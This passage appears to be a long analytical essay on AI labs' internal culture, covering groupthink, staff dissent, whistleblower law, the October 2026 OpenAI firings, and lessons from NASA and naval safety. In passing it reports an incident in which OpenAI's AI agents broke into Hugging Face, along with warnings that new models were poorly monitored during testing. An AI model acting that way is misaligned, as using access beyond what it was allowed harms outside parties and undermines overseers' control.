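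According to Janis, members of such a group come to believe that the group is morally right and unlikely to fail. They keep their doubts to themselves and press others to do the same, and some keep unwelcome information from the leader. Because nobody objects, everyone appears to agree, which makes it harder for the next doubter to speak. The group then considers too few alternatives and makes no plan for failure.

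AI labs meet several of these conditions, since their leaders have often known one another for years, believe their work is morally urgent and are racing competitors. But experimental support for the full theory is weak. Janis chose most of his cases because they had ended badly, so he would have missed close-knit groups that ignored warnings and got lucky, or that decided well. In a 1993 review, Ramon Aldag and Sally Riggs Fuller found that most of the support came from case studies of this kind, and that experiments had tested only parts of the theory.

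An early experiment did not support the part of Janis's theory most relevant to a friendly workplace, that cohesion harms a group's decisions. Matie Flowers reported in 1977 that teams whose leader pushed a preferred solution proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, but that close-knit teams did no worse than others. A laboratory experiment can't reproduce several years of friendship, so this result doesn't rule out Janis's idea. It does suggest that outsiders should ask whether an AI lab's leaders announce their own view before hearing other people's.

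### Vendrov's doubts

In his memoir of Anthropic, Ivan Vendrov describes his own silence. The memoir covers October 2022 to May 2023, starting when about forty people worked in the office. Vendrov warns that it is the experience of "one guy in a junior role" and not a description of what Anthropic is like. He reconstructed the gist of conversations from memory and changed some identifying details. Emotionally intense moments are overrepresented, partly because he remembers them better and partly because he can describe them without breaking the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. He says he has very little idea what the company is like now.

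He has also become a critic. In a companion essay, *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), he argues that Anthropic seeks power only if it can still be seen as good, above all by its own people. He adds that many individuals there sincerely pursue the good. This view may have influenced which memories he chose to share.

Anthropic had told him he could help decide how its models would be used for good, but by November 2022 he had found that most of the decisions had been made and that the company was pursuing customer-service automation to pay for bigger models. He also couldn't see how its alignment research, the work on making models behave as intended, would keep working as the models grew more powerful. He thought his colleagues were brilliant and the leadership "very responsive to criticism". He also knew he tended to like his own grand theories too much, so he put his doubts aside.

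In December a friend told Vendrov that he was obviously unhappy at the company. His gut agreed, but he writes, "I can't win any of the arguments." He concluded that he should work harder and find stronger evidence. In effect he was enforcing the rule about data on himself. The leaders' responsiveness may have made this easier, because an employee who gets a good answer may decide that the doubt was foolish, whereas a dismissive answer lets them blame the boss. Vendrov may also have been wrong, since people often lose arguments because their case is poor, and no company can act on every employee's gut feeling.

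Vendrov did complain to his manager that he wasn't getting to work on the projects he believed in. The manager suggested working more hours, so that he could do those projects as well as what the company needed. This would have increased his workload without changing the company's priorities.

Vendrov describes another moment at lunch, when someone said that they were all there because they were worried about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. One of his teammates replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool. There was an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded, and the conversation moved on. Nobody rebuked the teammate, but anyone at the table could have learned which answer was expected. De Dreu and Beersma note in *Minority Influence in Organizations* that newcomers quickly adopt a group's norms and side with its majority. Soon after that lunch,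 the journalist Kevin Roose, an outsider, noticed the same mood and wrote that dread was "a dominant theme" of his conversations at Anthropic (quoted in Willison, 2023).

On another occasion, the company surprised staff with all-you-can-eat sushi made by a visiting chef. The next day, a co-founder posted on Slack that the evening had made him uncomfortable and set the wrong tone, because they weren't there to get rich, and that he would have preferred rice and beans. The post was candid and fits the low-ego ideal well. But everyone who had enjoyed the dinner now knew that a founder disapproved of it, and a junior employee would have gained little by defending it publicly.

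### Agreeing on the aim, arguing about the means

Critics of mission-driven labs could read these scenes as signs that staff seem united because only a narrow range of opinion is acceptable. Hiring would filter out many people with other views, and awkward pauses would discourage the rest from speaking up, without anyone having to forbid dissent. Defenders can reply that a shared aim makes it easier to disagree about how to achieve it, because colleagues can treat an objection as help rather than an attack.

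Some testimony supports the reply. Drew Bent, who works at Anthropic, writes that internal dissent there is "alive and healthy" and often produces the most praised documents and Slack posts. He is a current employee writing in public, which is a reason for caution, but his account agrees with Avasare's and with Vendrov's remark about leaders. Vendrov's remark is stronger evidence because it comes from a critic.

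Research on cohesion also gives the reply some support. In 1994 Brian Mullen and three colleagues combined the results of experiments on cohesion and the quality of group decisions. Cohesion was linked to worse decisions the more a study defined it as members liking one another, and to better decisions the more a study defined it as commitment to the task. On this evidence, labs have more reason to worry about friendship than about a shared mission, and Anthropic's founders had both.

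But people must first agree on which questions are about means. Whether to postpone a launch by two weeks is clearly one of them. An engineer who thinks a safety test was faulty can appeal to a fear of catastrophe that almost everyone at Anthropic shares, which may well make it easier to speak up there than at a company where safety is one department's job. Whether Anthropic should build the most capable models at all is harder to classify. The founders see building them as a means to a safe outcome, but employees' jobs and shares depend on it, and many joined because they accepted the argument for it.

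Vendrov's doubts were about strategy, where the charge of narrowness is most plausible. Praise for dissenting documents wouldn't have helped him much, because such praise goes to well-argued documents, and he didn't think he could write one. His memoir is a single account of a much smaller company, so it can't show how common such doubts are today. Surveys may not show it either, if employees have talked themselves out of their doubts before anyone asks. Some people with fundamental objections will leave. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon did so in September 2026, with a public post that drew 159 million views.

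## What happens to staff who raise safety concerns

A norm of candour is easy for leaders to uphold until someone tells them what they don't want to hear. Chief executives can sincerely praise open argument for years without anyone learning how they would treat a person whose objection delays a launch or ends up in a newspaper. Formal protections help because leaders commit to them before they know whose objection will be inconvenient.

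Suppose an engineer has $4 million in unvested shares and thinks there is a 5% chance she would lose her job for reporting a flawed safety test. Her expected loss from reporting it is $200,000, a lot to risk on a concern that may be mistaken. A friendly culture may lower that 5%, but she has only her colleagues' assurances that it does. Anonymous reporting lowers it by hiding her name, although in a team of eight the details of a complaint often reveal who made it. A legal ban on retaliation makes it riskier for the company to dismiss her. Being able to report to the board helps if her complaint is about the executive who would normally hear it. Limits on non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise a former employer, let her speak after she leaves.

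### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He said his equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

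Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers to take shares back. Within days the company wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units" and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. Newsday attributed the change, which came only after the story was public, to outrage on social media.

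The agreements also affect how much weight to give older testimony about OpenAI. Former employees rarely criticised the company before May 2024, and an outsider at the time might have concluded that most had left happy.

Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, though never tied to vested equity, and said the company was removing them. His admission was candid, but it came after someone raised the matter on a public forum.

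On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Only seven gave their names, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

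Under the "right to warn" proposal, printed in full in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for ‘right to warn’*, companies would give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks. They would let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and discuss risks in public while protecting trade secrets. They would also agree not to punish people who release confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

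The request about confidential information is the most contentious. An employee may wrongly decide that the other channels have failed, and what they release could help a rival or an attacker. But whistleblower law has mostly protected people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. OpenAI responded that rigorous debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A company hotline does little for an employee whose concern is about the company itself.

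In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's severance and non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI about the complaint. Senator Brian Schatz and four other senators had noticed that OpenAI required its suppliers to ban retaliation and provide whistleblower channels. In a letter released by Schatz's office, they asked whether OpenAI did the same for its own staff and to whom its channels reported. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October.

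### Whistleblower law in late 2026

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, covers some reports of danger that don't involve a crime. It bars developers from retaliating against employees for such reports if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

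Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates and share reports with their directors at least once a quarter, which gives staff a route to the board even if the company would not have offered one.

SB 53 does not protect a product engineer who happens to notice something dangerous, although California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but not reports to journalists or independent safety groups.

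European law gives staff who raise safety concerns more protection. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. Employers with at least 50 workers must have a reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Workers can also go straight to the authorities. The directive protects workers who go public in some circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities fail to act in time. An employer that then punishes the worker must prove it had other grounds.

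OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them not to retaliate against workers who tell the EU's AI Office about systemic risks. But most of these labs' safety researchers work in San Francisco or London, and it is unclear how much EU rules would help them. London staff have Britain's 1998 whistleblowing law, which wasn't written with AI in mind.

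### What the labs promise

Anthropic's published promises are the most specific about safety. They appear in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links a model's capabilities to required safeguards. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to provide a way to take the report to the board if it concerned that officer. It also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing the clause. The officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of the seven co-founders, so the route to the board mattered more than it might at a company with a less united founding team. The channel covered only breaches of the policy, so an employee who thought the policy itself was too weak would have had to argue the point as they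 would with any other company policy.

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns is broader, covering many kinds of misconduct. It bans retaliation and offers an anonymous reporting line. The company's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of the RSP, directs staff to this policy if they suspect a breach of the framework. Google DeepMind relies more on its parent company's policies. Google's code of conduct prohibits retaliation against workers who report possible violations of the code, company policy or the law, and tells employees to speak up if they see something wrong. This is sensible as a general rule, but it wasn't designed for a researcher who has doubts about a particular model and no violation to report.

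*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0% to 100%. Risk governance made up a quarter of the total. It covers decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight, transparency and risk culture, including whether staff can speak up. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. All four worked for SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework.

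| Company | Overall score | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |

The criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which borrowed them from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so low scores are unsurprising in a young industry. The paper also recommends an audit function "isolated from peer pressure dynamics". This is useful in a friendly workplace, where an auditor who socialises with a team every day may find it hard to criticise them. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

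Stelling and colleagues graded only the companies' written safety frameworks. A company could therefore score badly despite good practices if its framework was vague, or score well on promises it ignored. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Separate documents, such as Google's code of conduct, earned no credit. Anthropic has since replaced the version of the RSP they assessed. The scores are fair evidence of what outsiders could hold each company to, but a researcher deciding whether to raise a concern would learn more from how the company treated the last person who raised one.

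### The October 2026 dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken trust essential to its work. It also alleged a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

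The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

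On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to three bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and denied leaking to The Information, which had reported on September 1 that the design of OpenAI's new Astra model raised security concerns. They said OpenAI had previously encouraged staff to disagree openly and consult outside experts, and that after such abrupt dismissals "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They also feared that the company would use their case to end METR's work or restrict what outside auditors could see.

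Each of them posted an account on social media, and Forlini compared the accounts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang wrote that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said that the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it but they never did.

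Balesni thought OpenAI had fired all three safety researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. According to the letter, he was working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that he took care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". He doesn't deny sharing material, so at least in his case, the disagreement seems to be about whether it was still sensitive and whether he had permission to share it.

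OpenAI responded on October 9 that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation, which is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says the company told him.

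Another Wall Street Journal report later that month gave more details, which Free Press Journal summarised in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). OpenAI had reportedly treated The Information's article as a possible leak. In September its security team called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Some of the messages had been set to disappear.

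On October 29, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they set a deadline of November 13 for answers to 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. Their letter, citing The New York Times, describes two other employees who had warned executives months before the Hugging Face incident that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for models to ship on time. A ban on retaliation would not by itself make executives act on such warnings.

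OpenAI did not publicly identify the information, the recipients or the specific rules. It may have good reasons, since describing a secret can reveal it and employers rarely discuss personnel matters in detail. But outsiders are left comparing a general accusation with three specific denials, and specific stories tend to sound more convincing whether or not they are true.

Both sides say they are defending trust. OpenAI said its work depended on "a high degree of trust", ABC News reported. The researchers wrote that people close to the risks must be able to work in "high-trust, high-bandwidth ways" with one another and with outsiders. OpenAI meant trusting employees to keep secrets, while the researchers meant trusting their employer not to punish them for seeking expert help. A lab needs both kinds of trust, but they conflict whenever an outside expert can't assess a danger without seeing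 something secret.

An employee accused of breaching trust also has difficulty defending herself, because she can't show that she deserved to be trusted in the way she could show that she followed a written rule. Any workplace that relies on shared understanding has this weakness, including Anthropic, where Amodei's frankness with staff depends on their keeping what he says to themselves.

### Confidentiality or retaliation?

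OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that they were fired for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He had also sent directors a memo criticising OpenAI's security, and he said the company told him the memo was why "this is a firing and not a warning". In June, the blogger Zvi wrote in *OpenAI #8* that he had not seen OpenAI deny this. In July, OpenAI told The New York Times that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

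In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed allowing sexual content in ChatGPT. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, OpenAI says she discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

In each case, someone objected to something, the company gave a different reason for dismissing them, and they disputed it. Raising concerns is a large part of a safety researcher's job, so almost any safety researcher whom a lab dismisses will have objected to something earlier, which can make the dismissal look suspicious whatever the reason for it. Safety researchers also talk to outsiders more than most of their colleagues do. Suppose they make up 10% of a lab's staff but 60% of the people who regularly exchange messages with outside researchers. If the lab punished three people chosen at random from all its staff,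 the chance that all three worked on safety would be 0.1%. If it chose them at random from the people who message outside researchers, the chance would be about 22%, and higher still if the three worked together.

Proof that an employee broke a rule would not settle why the company fired them. If many employees are careless with confidential material, a company that wants to get rid of a critic can often find a violation on the critic's phone. It is more useful to compare the critic with people who did the same thing but had not annoyed anyone. OpenAI's records might show whether it would also have fired a product engineer it found discussing model designs with a friend at another company in disappearing messages. It would also help to know whether the rule was in writing before September, who chose the three for investigation, and whether anyone considered a warning.

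The limited public evidence is mixed. The investigation reportedly began with a news story, not a complaint from the researchers. OpenAI also had reason to worry about security, since the authorities had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room used for executive meetings. The company had also tolerated plenty of dissent. According to the researchers' own letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on "pacing" AI development, and *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes staff who repeatedly clashed with company strategy in public.

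On the other side, OpenAI has not publicly accused the three of being The Information's source. The reasons Korbak and Wang say they heard have little in common, and one concerned contacts that were part of the job. Disappearing messages are weak evidence of misconduct, because people also use them to protect secrets. Sutskever testified that he sent his memo about Altman by disappearing email because he worried it would leak.

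Under SB 53, if employees show in court that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. Messages to an outside safety group are not protected reports, but warnings to a manager may be. The three could therefore win even if they broke a confidentiality rule, provided their internal warnings contributed to the decision and OpenAI could not meet that standard. But they could lose if OpenAI fired them only for talking to outside safety experts.

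An independent reviewer could read the surviving messages without publishing them. OpenAI used a law firm this way after the board crisis of 2023, although it released only a summary. In the meantime, its other employees have to guess what the case means for them, and a cautious person will probably stop talking to outside researchers, even about things OpenAI would be happy for them to discuss. OpenAI could prevent some of that by telling staff exactly which contacts need permission and who can give it, without revealing anything about the three people it fired.

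## How culture affects safety decisions

Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in, but the tests continued.

Culture can change a safety decision in three ways. It can help bad news reach the people who decide, it can lead them to take that news more seriously, and it can make staff willing to protest or leave if leaders ignore it.

Suppose a flaw that should delay a launch has an 80% chance of reaching the chief executive, who then has a 50% chance of ordering the delay. The overall chance of a delay is 40%. Raising the chance that the warning gets through to 95% would increase this to only about 48%, while a chief executive who acted on 80% of warnings would increase it to 64%. If the chief executive still acted on only half of warnings, but staff protests reversed 30% of the decisions to ignore one, the chance of a delay would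 be 52%. A lab whose leaders already hear most bad news therefore has more to gain from changing how they respond than from improving reporting.

Leaders who ignore warnings will probably receive fewer of them. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives three common reasons why people don't use systems for reporting hazards: the system is confusing, nobody follows up, or they fear someone will use the report against them.

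Leaders can also hear a warning and explain it away. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. Rates rose, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years after the change.

### A friendly culture is not a safety culture

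In the 1980s researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Karlene Roberts, began studying what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which ran dangerous technology with very few serious accidents. In one often-repeated story, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could suck it in. His superiors diverted airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and commended him at a ceremony the next day.

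An aircraft carrier, with its visible ranks and strict discipline, is very different from a low-ego start-up, and the seaman may not have liked his officers at all. But the navy treated a junior sailor's report as enough reason to stop flying, and his officers rewarded him for admitting a mistake that had caused them a lot of trouble.

According to Kroll and colleagues, such organisations tend to treat small irregularities as problems even when nothing has gone wrong yet, have people check one another's work independently, and value maintenance as well as new inventions. Many people share responsibility for safety, but everyone knows who makes each decision. After a failure, these organisations look for ways to improve the system before looking for someone to blame. Collegiality may make some of these practices easier, but a very friendly team could still follow none of them.

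AI labs can't simply copy the habits of aircraft carrier crews. A carrier crew lands aircraft thousands of times and learns from each landing, while a lab releases a few frontier models a year, each unlike the last. A carrier can also stop flying for an afternoon without losing customers to a competitor. And the Berkeley researchers picked organisations with good records, so they could not easily tell which habits had produced those records.

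In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. The shuttle broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. The investigation board concluded that NASA's organisational culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam".

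Foam had come off on most earlier flights without causing a disaster, so managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already named this habit the "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the Challenger shuttle, which exploded in 1986 after engineers warned against launching in the cold. The board also found that Columbia's engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, whereas NASA normally required proof that it was safe. They couldn't do so without the images. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email saying the refusal of images was "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it.

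NASA's staff cared intensely about their mission, but this shared purpose did not prevent the loss of Columbia's crew. The accident investigation board recommended an independent engineering authority, with its own funding, to control technical requirements and any waivers of them, rather than relying on managers to become more approachable.

Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as a component that an organisation can install to make itself safe. They draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey, who criticised engineers for treating culture like an operating system. In their view, culture affects which actions people consider possible and legitimate, such as a junior pilot overruling a senior one. They argue that whether such a challenge succeeds depends on whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive and accept the short-term loss, "rather than relitigating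 the issue each time".

The paper argues from past disasters and does not test its argument on AI labs. One of its four authors works at Google Research. The paper also dismisses worries about AI causing human extinction as speculative, a view many people at the labs would reject. But its point about deciding beforehand applies to extinction risks as well as other dangers, and it gives outsiders something to look for besides whether colleagues are pleasant.

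### The first Claude and the pledge to pause

By the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic had trained a version of Claude that it could have released. It held the model back, saying it wanted to do more safety testing and avoid setting off a race. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4.

Anthropic's leaders seem to have made the decision to hold back their chatbot themselves, so it is evidence of how much weight they gave to danger, but not of how they treated objections. The decision was expensive in hindsight, since OpenAI won a huge consumer market in the meantime. But Anthropic was a small research company then, and nobody knew how many people would want a chatbot, which made it easier to hold back than a product customers were waiting for. Amodei told TIME in 2024 that he suspected the decision was right but that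 it wasn't clear-cut.

Anthropic tried to settle such questions beforehand with its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who had overseen the policy, told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The company instead promised regular risk reports and public safety goals. It also said it would delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

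If employees objected, they did not stop the change. Culture may have had little to do with the change. Rivals had made no equally strict promise, Congress had not imposed one on everybody, and Anthropic had just raised money at a valuation of $380 billion. Tests that could clearly show whether a model was safe or dangerous were also proving hard to design, and a strict rule might have halted the company over a result that nobody could interpret. Amodei has since defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

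Flexibility is useful when a rule written in 2023 is applied to a model its writers didn't foresee. But it also means that an engineer with a worrying result in 2027 will have to win an argument the old policy had already settled, perhaps while customers wait and the share price falls. If the policy also depends on whether the company is leading, her case is harder still, because a company can nearly always find a measure on which it is behind.

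Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that organisations drift towards higher risk in predictable ways, especially when pressure to cut costs dominates. Each step usually looks reasonable to the people who take it. The new policy fits this pattern, but it is also consistent with a company learning sensibly from experience. The founders' trust in one another may have made the change easier, because people who are sure of their own motives may see less need to bind themselves.

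### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and posted his reasons on X. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and was leaving the industry after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, because both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate under such pressure, but did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

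Coxon objected to the whole enterprise rather than a particular launch. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared it would because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He had been there for only four months, so he may have missed earlier compromises or sacrifices. He gave up his Anthropic shares but kept equity in OpenAI, so his criticism of both companies is more credible than an attack on a rival would be.

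Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported Coxon openly. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at above 10%. He thought the company was doing what it could but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) reports that, in internal messages The New York Times saw, one employee wrote that the only difference was that what they had all been saying was now public. The blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) quotes even Amodei as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

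Few large companies would let a senior scientist say what Hubinger did about their main project. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers weeks later, though it gave a different reason. Hubinger's post is therefore good evidence that people at Anthropic can talk about catastrophe, but weaker evidence that they can oppose a decision, because most of the company already shares his fear and he did not ask it to stop anything.

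Coxon's resignation had no easily identifiable effect on Anthropic's decisions. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that the company had already said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". It kept building models and sold shares to the public in November. On the day trading began, Coxon spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI, according to Nolan. For paddo, Amodei's agreement shows that he and Coxon disagreed about what to do but never about the facts. A company can be completely candid about a danger without settling that kind of disagreement.

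The resignation may have had more effect across the industry. Egypt Independent reports that about a dozen employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google described using encrypted chats and private dinners to organise, and that some urged executives to pause development. Their organising across companies suggests that some of the people most worried about racing now think no single lab can stop it. The secrecy doesn't prove that they were afraid of their bosses, since people at different companies could hardly have organised on one employer's Slack.

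### Leike and the promised chips

Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. He and Ilya Sutskever had led Superalignment, a team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised this work a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. When he left, Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power, that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for quite some time, and that safety culture and processes had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

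Fortune (2024) argued that the departures of so many senior safety and policy staff probably had something to do with the tone Altman set. It also reported that Gretchen Krueger, a departing policy researcher, suggested that the company was sowing divisions among its staff. However, several of these departures followed the November 2023 crisis, which had damaged relations among the executives for reasons beyond safety.

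According to Leike, the leaders had heard his concerns but gave them too little weight. Another explanation is that chips were scarce and every team wanted more. The product teams may have sincerely believed that revenue from ChatGPT would pay for later safety research. The teams could disagree about whether a request served safety or internal politics, but an independent auditor could check whether a team received the share of computing power it was promised. OpenAI did not publish the figures.

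Altman replied that Leike was right and OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company broke up the team and moved its work elsewhere. Before the end of the month, the board formed a safety and security committee, which included Altman until that September. Leike had joined Anthropic by then, so he stood to gain if OpenAI looked bad, though he made his criticisms before announcing the move.

His departure embarrassed OpenAI into making some changes, but it also removed one of the people most likely to object next time. If everyone who cares about a problem leaves over it, the people who remain will agree with each other more easily.

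### Researchers against a donation

OpenAI's researchers had more success in 2026, over politics. Greg Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). The group campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter regulation of AI and data centres, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026).

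In July, seven current OpenAI employees were reported to have given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a group that supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules and was founded partly to oppose Brockman's side (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). Other employees openly criticised Brockman's donation. Around the end of September, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million, which had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

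The employees' money was less than 1% of the sum Brockman withheld, so their influence must have come from something other than money. A headline in the Emirati newspaper الإمارات اليوم, *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026), attributed the retreat to fear that talented staff would leave for Anthropic. Curi makes a similar argument about the whole industry. The best researchers are so scarce that some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor said that chief executives must embrace safety and regulation to keep them.

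Researchers also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting state regulation towards working with lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a California bill requiring independent audits. An OpenAI spokesperson said that internal debate was a good thing but that what the company saw in its own technology "ultimately drives our policy positions". OpenAI has a reason to say this, since it would rather look responsive to evidence than to threats, but the researchers also have a reason to overstate their influence.

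Both could be partly right. Public hostility to AI was growing, safety incidents had drawn scrutiny, and companies that expected regulation had started trying to shape it. The midterm elections were also about five weeks away when Brockman's decision became public, so the second donation would have had little time to influence them. The donation is still the clearest case here of staff pressure preceding a reversal, since Lovely based his account on messages from the dispute.

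None of these reversals delayed a model. A political donation from the president's own fortune is fairly easy to give up, and supporting a bill is much easier than postponing a launch. Curi reports that researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, but that dispute too was about how the company should behave towards the government.

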